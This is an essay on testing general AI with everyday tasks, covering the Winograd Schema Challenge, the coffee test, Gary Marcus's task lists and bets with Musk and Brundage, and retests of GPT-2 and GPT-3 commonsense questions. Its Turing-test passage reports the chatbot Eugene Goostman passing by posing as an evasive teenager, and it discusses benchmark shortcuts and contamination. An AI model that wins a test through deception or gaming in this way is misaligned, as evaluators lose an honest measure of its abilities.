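# Everyday tasks as tests of general AI: what critics of scaling proposed and how AI systems have done

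## Why test general intelligence with everyday tasks rather than benchmark scores?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth, flexibility and reliability of human intelligence. Computer scientists took up the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when many of them felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that those who talked of AGI were trying to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Definitions still vary. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that there is no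 such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people.

There is also no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

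Systems such as Astra developed from large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Multimodal models also take in images, sound or video. Developers have improved both kinds of model largely by scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. Whether scaling alone leads to AGI is disputed. Gary Marcus, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, is one of the critics who doubt it, and he has done much to turn that doubt into tests that a system could pass or fail.

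The usual evidence in this dispute is benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare systems. Once the best systems score close to the maximum, their scores no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. AGI Society notes that ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, warns against reading even a saturated score as proof of AGI.

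Contamination is harder to see. If the test questions, or discussions of them, were in a model's training text, a right answer may reflect only memorization. Mitchell criticizes exams such as the SAT and the bar exam on these grounds, saying they cannot distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that can learn and adapt. Even an uncontaminated exam can mislead. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, observes in a text for the OECD that people who design exams for humans assume the test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also follow a phone call from an upset client, so examiners never needed to test for that, but they would need to with a machine.

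### The case for everyday tasks

A system can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and the Turing test provides a crude example. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine try to pass for a human in conversation. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced about a third of the judges at one such contest by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa who never gave a straight answer. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4." Marcus concluded in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* that the way to win the Turing test is to deceive. Such shortcuts are hard to rule out when a test has a narrow and familiar format, because developers can study the format. Everyday tasks give them less to study. For example, anyone who has followed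 a film, whichever film it is, can explain what the characters wanted and why.

Marcus has for years based his argument on rare events. After Elon Musk said in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus replied with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, in which he described the long tail problem. Systems that learn from data handle common situations well because developers have masses of data on them, and this makes the whole problem look nearly solved. The same systems struggle in rare situations, where there is very little data, while a person can work out what an unfamiliar thing might be and how it might have got there. Marcus took his examples from driving. Cars that did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto had trouble in snow or rain, and a "summoned" Tesla crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

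Suppose that one situation in twenty is rare, and that a system fails in every rare one. It would score 95% on a benchmark of separate questions that included rare situations at that rate. If the same system had to cook a dinner that involved forty situations, with rare ones just as common, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). This assumes that the situations are independent and that any failure ruins the meal. The second assumption is harsh, since cooks often recover from mistakes. Still, a long task will usually include a rare situation, unlike a short question.

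The argument does not settle whether more data would solve the problem of rare cases. A defender of scaling can reply that cases that are rare in a small training set may be common in a vast one, and Marcus himself called outliers a major problem with no known robust solution, not an insoluble one. His driving examples are also dated. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, now publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, and AGI Society lists these comparisons among the longer-standing benchmarks outside text.

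Fixed benchmarks are also a poor test of whether a system is general, because developers can prepare for them. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) required an AGI to take on new tasks without reprogramming and without depending on a fixed library of objects and events. They gave the example of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy but fumbled a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which Adams and colleagues likened to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. The tests that critics prefer therefore tend to include something nobody could have prepared for, such as a stranger's kitchen or a novel that came out last week.

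### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Marcus and Davis had reason to distrust short questions with exact answers, because they had helped to develop a famous set of them, the Winograd Schema Challenge. They and three colleagues recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022).

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test that would be easy to mark and hard to game. He based it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader must use something else to choose, presumably the knowledge that fearing violence is a reason to refuse a permit and advocating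 it is a reason to be refused one. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, which must sound natural and must not be solvable by simple word association. Levesque's rules excluded, for instance, a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" tend to occur together.

The pairing also prevents simple rules from working. The examiners pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right half the time, no better than guessing. People should score close to 100%. The designers attributed the difference to common sense, including knowledge of containers and weights, gratitude, and acceptable behavior at a party.

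The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, an international AI conference. The speech-recognition company Nuance offered $25,000 for a system that scored at least 90% in two rounds. True Winograd schemas are hard to write, so the first round used 60 simpler pronoun problems, most of them from existing books and articles. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that four teams entered six programs. The best program got 29 of the 60 right (48.33%), and the top score rose to 58.33% after the organisers corrected some punctuation in the input files. No program reached the second round. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people, tested beforehand on a larger pool of problems, agreed with the intended answers 91% of the time. The contest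 was offered again in 2018, but Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship and the prize, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promotes the challenge.

By then, AI systems were close to solving the problem. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance accuracy on the original collection was 57.1%, in 2018. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and another group reached 90.1% that November. Both groups took language models already trained on large bodies of text and trained them further on problems of the same kind.

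Kocijan later joined Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern to write a retrospective on the challenge. They conclude that it was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. The questions were part of the problem. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by word association alone. For example, if a tree crashes through the roof and "it" needs repair, "it" is the roof, because people speak of repairing roofs but not trees. When another group tightened the marking and corrected for such associations and for leakage from the training data, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. The questions also covered common sense unevenly. Only one schema dealt with what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any dealt with farm work or crafts such as knitting.

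The designers' deeper mistake was to infer that because people seem to use common sense to resolve the pronouns in Winograd schemas, a machine would have to do the same. With enough text, a model can learn linguistic patterns that resolve the pronoun in another schema, about a trophy that won't fit in a suitcase, but it may still be unable to use the same facts about size to plan how to load a container.

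Kocijan and colleagues judged the Winograd Schema Challenge inadequate only after machines had passed it, which may look like changing the standard after the fact. Earlier objections from others partly answer that suspicion. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would encourage clever brute-force techniques without advancing understanding. The same year, Ed Hovy, a language researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could crack it, and Kocijan later did. The episode shows that a high score was poor evidence of common sense, but not that the systems had none. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest experiments casting doubt on the scores covered fine-tuned systems, not the more recent successes of models without that special training.

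They doubted that any collection of small instances of one simple task could test common sense, and suggested larger tasks instead: reading a long document and answering free-form questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. This meant giving up the clear-cut measure that had made the challenge attractive.

### Earlier proposals for tests of this kind

As early as 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an employment test. To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. The fraction of those jobs they could do would measure progress. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. He argued for general-purpose systems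 that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a person can, rather than a separate machine for each.

The coffee test is one task from that programme. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a test procedure. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no link to the team and no special knowledge of robots. It knocks, explains itself, finds the kitchen and what it needs, makes coffee to the occupant's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It must avoid bumping into pets and cope with having knocked at the wrong door. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this almost anywhere after a week's practice in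 various homes. A team might give the robot a database of every coffee maker on the market, but it could hardly program the hand movements in advance for every machine, cupboard and worktop.

This was one of seven scenarios in their paper. In others, a system would learn video games its developers had never seen, work through a school reading curriculum, or retell a film in words. They preferred moderately broad families of tasks to highly specific ones because a list of specific tasks encourages what they called the "big switch statement", a set of narrow programs, one per task, with a selector to choose among them. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, listed the coffee test and the employment test alongside a robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree as a human student would.

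Marcus proposed his own test in 2014, during the fuss over Eugene Goostman. On the radio that June, he agreed that the Turing test had become "a gullibility test" and suggested that a machine should instead watch a YouTube video or a television broadcast and answer questions about it (WKNO FM, 2014). He had already described this comprehension challenge in *The New Yorker*. The program would have to handle any video, and one of his sample questions was why Walter White, the hero of the series *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed. According to Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship*, the material should also include films or books that nobody has yet summarised on the web, a condition that anticipates the worry about contamination.

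In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) give the example of a newly published spy thriller. A competent system should be able to say which character leaked the secrets, whether the CIA director was good or evil, why the protagonist flew to Moscow and how the story makes the reader feel. To choose questions for such a test, they proposed a game for three strangers, a reader and a judge who have the book and a guesser who does not. In each round, the reader or the guesser asks a question, both answer it, and the judge tries to tell from the anonymous answers which of the two has read the book. All questions and answers are recorded on a shared whiteboard, so the guesser learns as the game goes on. When the judge can no longer do better than chance, the whiteboard holds roughly what a reader would know, and its questions can serve as the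 test.

Charles Ortiz, who worked on the Winograd contest at Nuance, proposed an embodied test of physical skill as well as language. In the first track, a robot would build a structure from a pile of parts by following written, spoken and illustrated instructions, as people do with flat-pack furniture. In the second, it would face open-ended challenges with toy blocks, such as attaching a garage to a house it had just built. At the end of each track, the robot would explain what it had done.

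### What such tests cost

The usual objection to all of these proposals is that they take a lot of work to run and are hard to score precisely, while a benchmark is easy to run and gives an exact score. Scientific American, in a survey of the new tests printed alongside Marcus's article, described Ortiz's test as "cumbersome, tedious and difficult to automate" and school exams for machines as "cheap and abundant". It is also much easier to get statistical power from a benchmark. A hundred Winograd questions are more than enough to distinguish a system that guesses from one that reads like a person, and a computer can mark them instantly. Running the coffee test that many times would require a hundred willing households and someone to decide what counts as acceptable coffee.

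Adams and colleagues warned that a loosely specified task can produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers then find very hard to repeat or compare with their own work. They admitted that their own challenges were far less well specified than a chess contest, and defended this by saying that human intelligence is itself complex and varied. That explains the vagueness, but it doesn't help a referee decide whether a robot is a competent cook.

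Benchmarks are easy to score, but it can be hard to decide which questions belong in them. Anyone could count the right answers in the Winograd challenge, but Kocijan and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to say whether a given schema met the rules. It was unclear where word association ends and common sense begins, or which body of text to use when counting associations. Writing the questions was also slow, and Davis, who wrote most of them, managed three an hour. Researchers had suggested early on that systems should also explain how they had interpreted the pronoun, but the designers declined because they saw no clear way to mark an explanation. The designers now think that if they had required explanations, they would probably have written a paper about the difficulty of marking them instead. In 2022 Marcus and Davis accepted that difficulty when they proposed five open-ended tasks,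 ranging from following a film to formalising mathematical proofs.

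## Which tasks did the critics propose, and on what terms?

### The five tasks of 2022

Marcus put the five tasks at the end of his open letter to Elon Musk. He wanted to bet against Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029, but he thought the term "AGI" was too vague to bet on. He defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who gave the term its current meaning, said he was happy with this definition.

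A definition of this kind still can't tell two bettors who has won. Marcus therefore adapted a list that he and Davis had just written for someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting website. He worded each item as a prediction of failure. In 2029, he wrote, AI will not be able to:

- watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations, going beyond the literal text;
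- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or in conversation with a non-expert (gluing existing libraries together doesn't count);
- turn arbitrary published proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, into a symbolic form that a program can verify.

Marcus ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people, from the easiest to those that require great expertise. The order may be different for machines, and some people who followed the challenge wondered aloud which task AI would accomplish first.

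The variety of the list reflects his argument in the letter that seeing a color, planning a vacation, understanding a sentence and moving a limb all work differently. He considered deep learning, the method behind today's large neural networks, decent at recognizing objects but not nearly as good at planning or reading. If he is right, success at one of the five tasks is weak evidence that a system can do the others. The code task also fits his complaint that engineers lack an adequate method for building complex cognitive systems and often cause a new problem when they fix an old one.

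For Musk or anyone else to win the bet, at least three of the five predictions would have to be wrong. Marcus argued that if AI could do only one or two of the tasks, nobody could claim to have achieved the "general" part of AGI. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three, because three separate systems would not be general.

The rule is more lenient than it looks, because films and novels call for much the same understanding of people and plots. A system that had this understanding and could also write reliable code would win without having to cook. Marcus also put no numbers on "reliably" or "competent". He asked Musk to get in touch to agree on ground rules, but a week later he had not heard back.

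The stake began at $100,000. The entrepreneur and author Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and within days other experts had raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on the foundation's website beside an earlier one between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, tweeted that the tests would signify real progress. Wadhwa and Marcus admitted that half a million dollars was "chump change" to Musk, but they wanted public figures who hype AI to stand by their claims. They read his silence as a sign that his forecast was offhand, though it is weak evidence of that because someone so rich has many reasons to ignore a bet.

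### From five tasks to ten

In 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus put the larger offer to Musk in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and again Musk did not respond. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about it and got no reply.

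A few days later Marcus published an essay explaining why he wouldn't take the bet if he were Musk. He took the forecast to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. One counterexample would refute that, so he listed candidates. Eleven were things he said ordinary people do. Seven of these need a body or a vehicle; examples are cleaning an unfamiliar apartment, babysitting, riding a mountain bike through a forest and making breakfast in a random kitchen. The other four are following a new film, learning a new video game, writing biographies and obituaries, and writing legal briefs. He added three things that some of the most skilled people manage at least occasionally: Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

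The ten tasks combine the lists of 2022 and 2024. Marcus agreed on them with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years and was optimistic about the pace of progress. They published the bet on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need human expertise and four test the limits of the most proficient humans. They don't say which tasks belong in each group, but the order of their list suggests the grouping in this table.

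| Task (shortened) | Relation to the five tasks of 2022 | Apparent difficulty group |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Continues the film task, with fuller wording from 2024 | Ordinary adult |
| Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Continues the novel task | Ordinary adult |
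| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | New | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | New | Ordinary adult |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | New | Expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Continues the code task | Expert |
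| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | New | Most proficient humans |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | New | Most proficient humans |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | New | Most proficient humans |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a program can verify | Continues the proofs task | Most proficient humans |

Some of these placements are debatable. Marcus's essay had counted legal briefs among the things ordinary people do, though few people without legal training could write a persuasive one. The biography task seems within an ordinary adult's ability, but a later amendment asks for the length and quality of a New York Times obituary. The "hallucinations" in that task are false statements that a model presents as fact.

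Some of the tasks also became stricter. In 2022 the system only had to give an accurate account of what was going on in a film. Now it may not read reviews beforehand, and it must notice the plot twist, get the jokes and not reveal the ending. The books, screenplays and discoveries must come about "with little or no human involvement", a condition that was not in the 2024 essay. The code task did not change. After publication, Marcus and Brundage made the proofs task easier by changing it to a test on 20 papers that build on mathematics already available in formal libraries.

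The Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks are an odd choice for a test of general intelligence, because hardly any human could do even one of them. Marcus first listed them as counterexamples to a claim about AI smarter than any human. A reader who commented under the bet objected that those achievements would show substantially more capability than he expected of AGI, and told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. Marcus and Brundage claim only that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. That claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply that a system that managed only seven would lack generality.

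### The terms of the bet

If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome. They may consult anyone and take months to decide, and they have broad discretion, including in judging how general the successful systems are.

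The rule on separate systems is looser than the one Marcus had added to the five tasks half a year earlier. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable, provided it is cheap enough that the result is not a bespoke system for a single task. Marcus and Brundage reason that nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay without ever having seen a film, and that the ability to adapt is part of intelligence. They don't say whether two or three systems could share the ten tasks, so the judges would have to decide that too.

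As a guide to modest costs, they suggest $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work per task, or $10 million and about two years of one person's labor for all ten. This is a small budget for an AI company, though it would pay for a good deal of fine-tuning and a fairly elaborate harness.

A task also counts as passed if a system could do it at this cost by the end of 2027, even if nobody has built that system. Marcus and Brundage didn't want a task to fail merely because it had no commercial potential. Few companies, for example, have much reason to build a machine that turns old proofs into formal ones. The clause is fair to Brundage, but it makes judging harder, because the judges may have to estimate what a small team could have achieved with existing models. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that the task was impossible, since a better-designed attempt might have succeeded.

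The bet between Marcus and Brundage leaves out cooking and every other task that needs physical action. They didn't want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The exclusion makes the bet easier to judge and probably easier to win. It also drops cooking, the task on the 2022 list least like what a language model does. A system could therefore pass all ten tasks without showing that it can do physical work such as making coffee.

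In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online forum thread, quotes the remark.

### What the odds imply

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so to break even on average he needs a 20,000/22,000 chance of winning, or about 91%. The bet favors Marcus if his chance of winning is above about 9%, so his acceptance reveals very little about his confidence. A note added to the bet warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

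In a footnote, both men pledge to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Suppose each would otherwise have given the same amount to a charity of his own choice. Brundage then gains control of Marcus's $2,000 if he wins and gives up control of his own $20,000 if he loses. The ratio is still ten to one and the break-even point is still 91%, but each man now stands to lose only the difference in value between his preferred charity and his opponent's, which for Brundage is very little if he thinks well of the charities Marcus would choose.

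The threshold of eight makes the bet much harder for Brundage than it first appears. Even if a system did the other seven tasks, he would lose unless it could also write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays or make Nobel-caliber discoveries. If the seven were certain and these three were independent and equally likely, each of the three would need a chance of about 55% for his overall chance to reach 91%, because all three would then fail about 9% of the time (0.45 to the power of 3). But the three chances are probably linked, since a system that could write a great novel could perhaps also write a great screenplay, and in that case each would have to be more likely still.

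Forecasters expected Marcus to win his bet with Brundage. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage would lose more than $16,000 on average. The same page listed a 96% forecast that more than two of Marcus's proposed AI achievements would happen before 2030, with 99% for the task involving a novel and 90% for the proofs. A forecaster could consistently expect Marcus to win the bet but lose the five-task challenge, because the challenge allows two more years, requires only three successes out of five, and includes no prizewinning books or discoveries.

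### Bets and tests from others

Marcus and Brundage disagree about dates, and Marcus also doubts scaling itself. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports an October 2025 lecture in which he called the supposed laws of scaling mere empirical observations, like Moore's Law, and not properties of the universe. Brundage thinks very rapid progress is the default, so he favors measures to slow it. Others who proposed concrete tests in the 2020s either had no objection to scaling or did not discuss it.

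Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study AI trends, offered a bet in April 2022, about seven weeks before Marcus wrote to Musk. They were responding to a post on the forum LessWrong whose author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) listed seven events and bet that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds up to the start of 2026, or three to one in their own favor up to the start of 2030.

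Five of the events concerned computers alone:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam;
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- first-attempt success on more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on questions that were clearly absent from the training data;
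- a single training run on hardware worth $1 billion, or one that used more than 10^30 arithmetic operations.

The remaining two were set in the physical world. Tesla's self-driving software would have to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, and a robot would have to wash dishes, unload an ordinary dishwasher and stack the dishes in a cabinet.

Barnett and Besiroglu defined the dishwasher task much more precisely than Marcus defined his kitchen task. The robot could take at most 20% longer than a person and had to keep its error rate below 1%, where an error meant anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. The dishes had to start in a natural arrangement, which ruled out movements programmed in advance. A video without failure rates did not count as evidence. If the bettors disagreed, they would email the robot's developers to ask whether it met the conditions.

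Two people accepted: a user called Tomás B., who staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger, who staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030, which made sense only if he was at least 75% sure. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

Barnett's explanation is a useful warning to anyone who sets such tests. He had relied on other people's claims that MATH was difficult. When he downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model, so it showed little about what larger models could do. On APPS, incorrect programs turned out to be able to pass every test case. The computing power used for training had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that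 trend would easily have met the condition on training runs. He also came to think that 100,000 miles was not very far, since most drivers cover far more in a lifetime. The dishwasher was the only item on which he still suspected that he and Besiroglu had been fundamentally right.

AI models reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in 2025, though all of them failed the sixth problem, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes. About three years after the offer, a forum reader observed that all the benchmark and mathematics items had been met, but Tesla's had not.

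Neither Besiroglu nor Barnett doubted scaling. Besiroglu has guessed that computing power and new methods contributed about equally to how well models perform in use, with computing power probably mattering more in the initial training. Barnett doubted that success on benchmarks would quickly transform the economy. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he leaned towards betting on transformative AI before 2039, barring a coordinated delay or unrelated catastrophe. He had expected AI to beat each of the benchmarks well before AGI, so losing the bet on them did not change his basic picture, although he shortened his forecasts.

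Some readers objected that the offer did not test the claim that prompted it, because a person who thinks something is 30% likely has no reason to bet on it at even odds. Barnett replied that his seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took seriously the prospect of AGI within a few years should think them much more than 30% likely. Other readers pointed out that someone who expects a catastrophe has little use for winnings paid afterwards. These are good reasons not to treat refusing a bet as an admission of doubt, and the same caution applies to Musk.

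Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, wanted a test of commercial competence. According to Fortune (2023), the "modern Turing test" in his book *The Coming Wave* requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The AI would have to devise an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* reports that Suleyman thought the industry paid too much attention to distant AGI and should first aim for "artificial capable intelligence", programs that can set goals and carry out complex tasks with minimal human help. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports that he expected AI to create and sell products autonomously within two years.

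Suleyman's test is appealing because a bank balance can be checked without a panel of judges. But it is a noisy measure, because a good product can fail and a poor one can sell well because it is fashionable. Most competent people also could not achieve a tenfold return, so a failure would not distinguish a weak system from an ordinary entrepreneur. To learn much from the test, one would have to run it many times, at $100,000 a run, and compare the results with those of people who started with the same sum.

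Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, works on a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and reveals nothing about it in advance. For instance, the subject might train as a call-center operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would.

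This is close to Nilsson's employment test, restricted to jobs that a remote worker could do, and the secrecy keeps developers from preparing for it. But Ng's pass condition requires only a single work task. A system that happened to be good at call-center work could pass with one judge and fail with the next, so a claim of generality would need many judges and many jobs, and Ng doesn't say how many.

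Ng criticizes companies that promise AGI within a few quarters by lowering the standard for what counts as AGI. His letter doesn't argue against scaling, and he describes AI as being on "an amazing trajectory". He worries that such promises lead students to avoid whole fields of study and executives to misjudge their investments, and that they could inflate a bubble whose collapse would set AI back. He writes that it would be good if every system failed his test, because that would calm the hype.

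## What became of the short, easy questions that earlier models failed?

Marcus's five tasks and the ten in his bet with Brundage mostly take hours or weeks to attempt. Before he proposed either list, he tested language models with questions that take seconds, such as how many cookies there are if four plates hold one cookie each. Almost any adult gets these right, so a wrong answer from a machine that writes fluent prose is striking. The questions are also easy for anyone to repeat, and many people have tried them on later models.

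### Marcus and Davis's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 learned to continue text by training on 40 gigabytes of it from 8 million websites. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus gave it passages to finish. After "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it wrote "Greek", and it did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. It did worse with five smaller places that its training text presumably mentioned less often, a small example of the long tail problem. It correctly gave Spanish for the Spanish city of Figueres, but its other four answers were wrong, including Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg.

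GPT-2 was no better at counting or logic. Marcus gave it the premises that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. In one attempt, it generated a continuation in which Peter hadn't known until that night that Susan was a ghost. Marcus argued that predicting the next word is only one part of understanding, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

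OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to it, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions in August 2020. Their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, included six of the failures. One prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

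*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) gives the full set of 157 tests, built from about 80 distinct examples. GPT-3 had 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. These figures don't show how often it failed at common sense in general, because Davis and Marcus meant the questions to be hard. They had also dropped questions that AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, answered reasonably. They disclosed this, along with every prompt and setting.

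### The retests

In June 2022 Scott Alexander put many of the failed questions to a newer version of GPT-3. The table gives some of the results from *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Prompt (shortened) | Earlier answer | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Four plates with one cookie on each: the total is... | GPT-2: 24 | 4 |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent... | GPT-2: Creole | Greek |
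| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now... | GPT-2: on an old genie in a little tower in England | In my purse |
| You add a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drink it. | GPT-3: You are now dead | You take a sip to see if the taste is ruined |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway, so you will have to... | GPT-3: remove the door and saw it in half | Remove the table's legs |
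| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaner's? | GPT-3: I have a lot of clothes | At the dry cleaner's |
| Don't get Jack a top. He has a top. He will... | GPT-3: get a top | Like a bottom |

By Alexander's count, the newer model got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 questions right, and four and a half of six GPT-3 questions. The first score is a range because some of the marking is debatable. For example, both GPT-2 and the newer model wrote that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Marcus counted that as an error, but Alexander replied that Americans don't tell each other they are fluent in English, so a speaker who mentions fluency probably means another language.

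He also found that the newer model could locate the keys if he asked a direct question instead of leaving a sentence unfinished. Marcus and Davis had anticipated this defence. They had got GPT-3 to call the juice mixture safe by turning the story into a multiple-choice question, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. A successful rewording is decent evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge in some form, but it is much less useful to someone with a new question, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to reword.

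Wording already mattered a great deal with GPT-3. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes a retest of the questions Marcus had put to GPT-2. The user first told GPT-3 that the text was a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly, and GPT-3 handled all the questions well. But when one of Alexander's readers specified that the top in the question about Jack was a children's toy, GPT-3 still wrote that Jack would like a bottom, and explained that the top was a piece of clothing.

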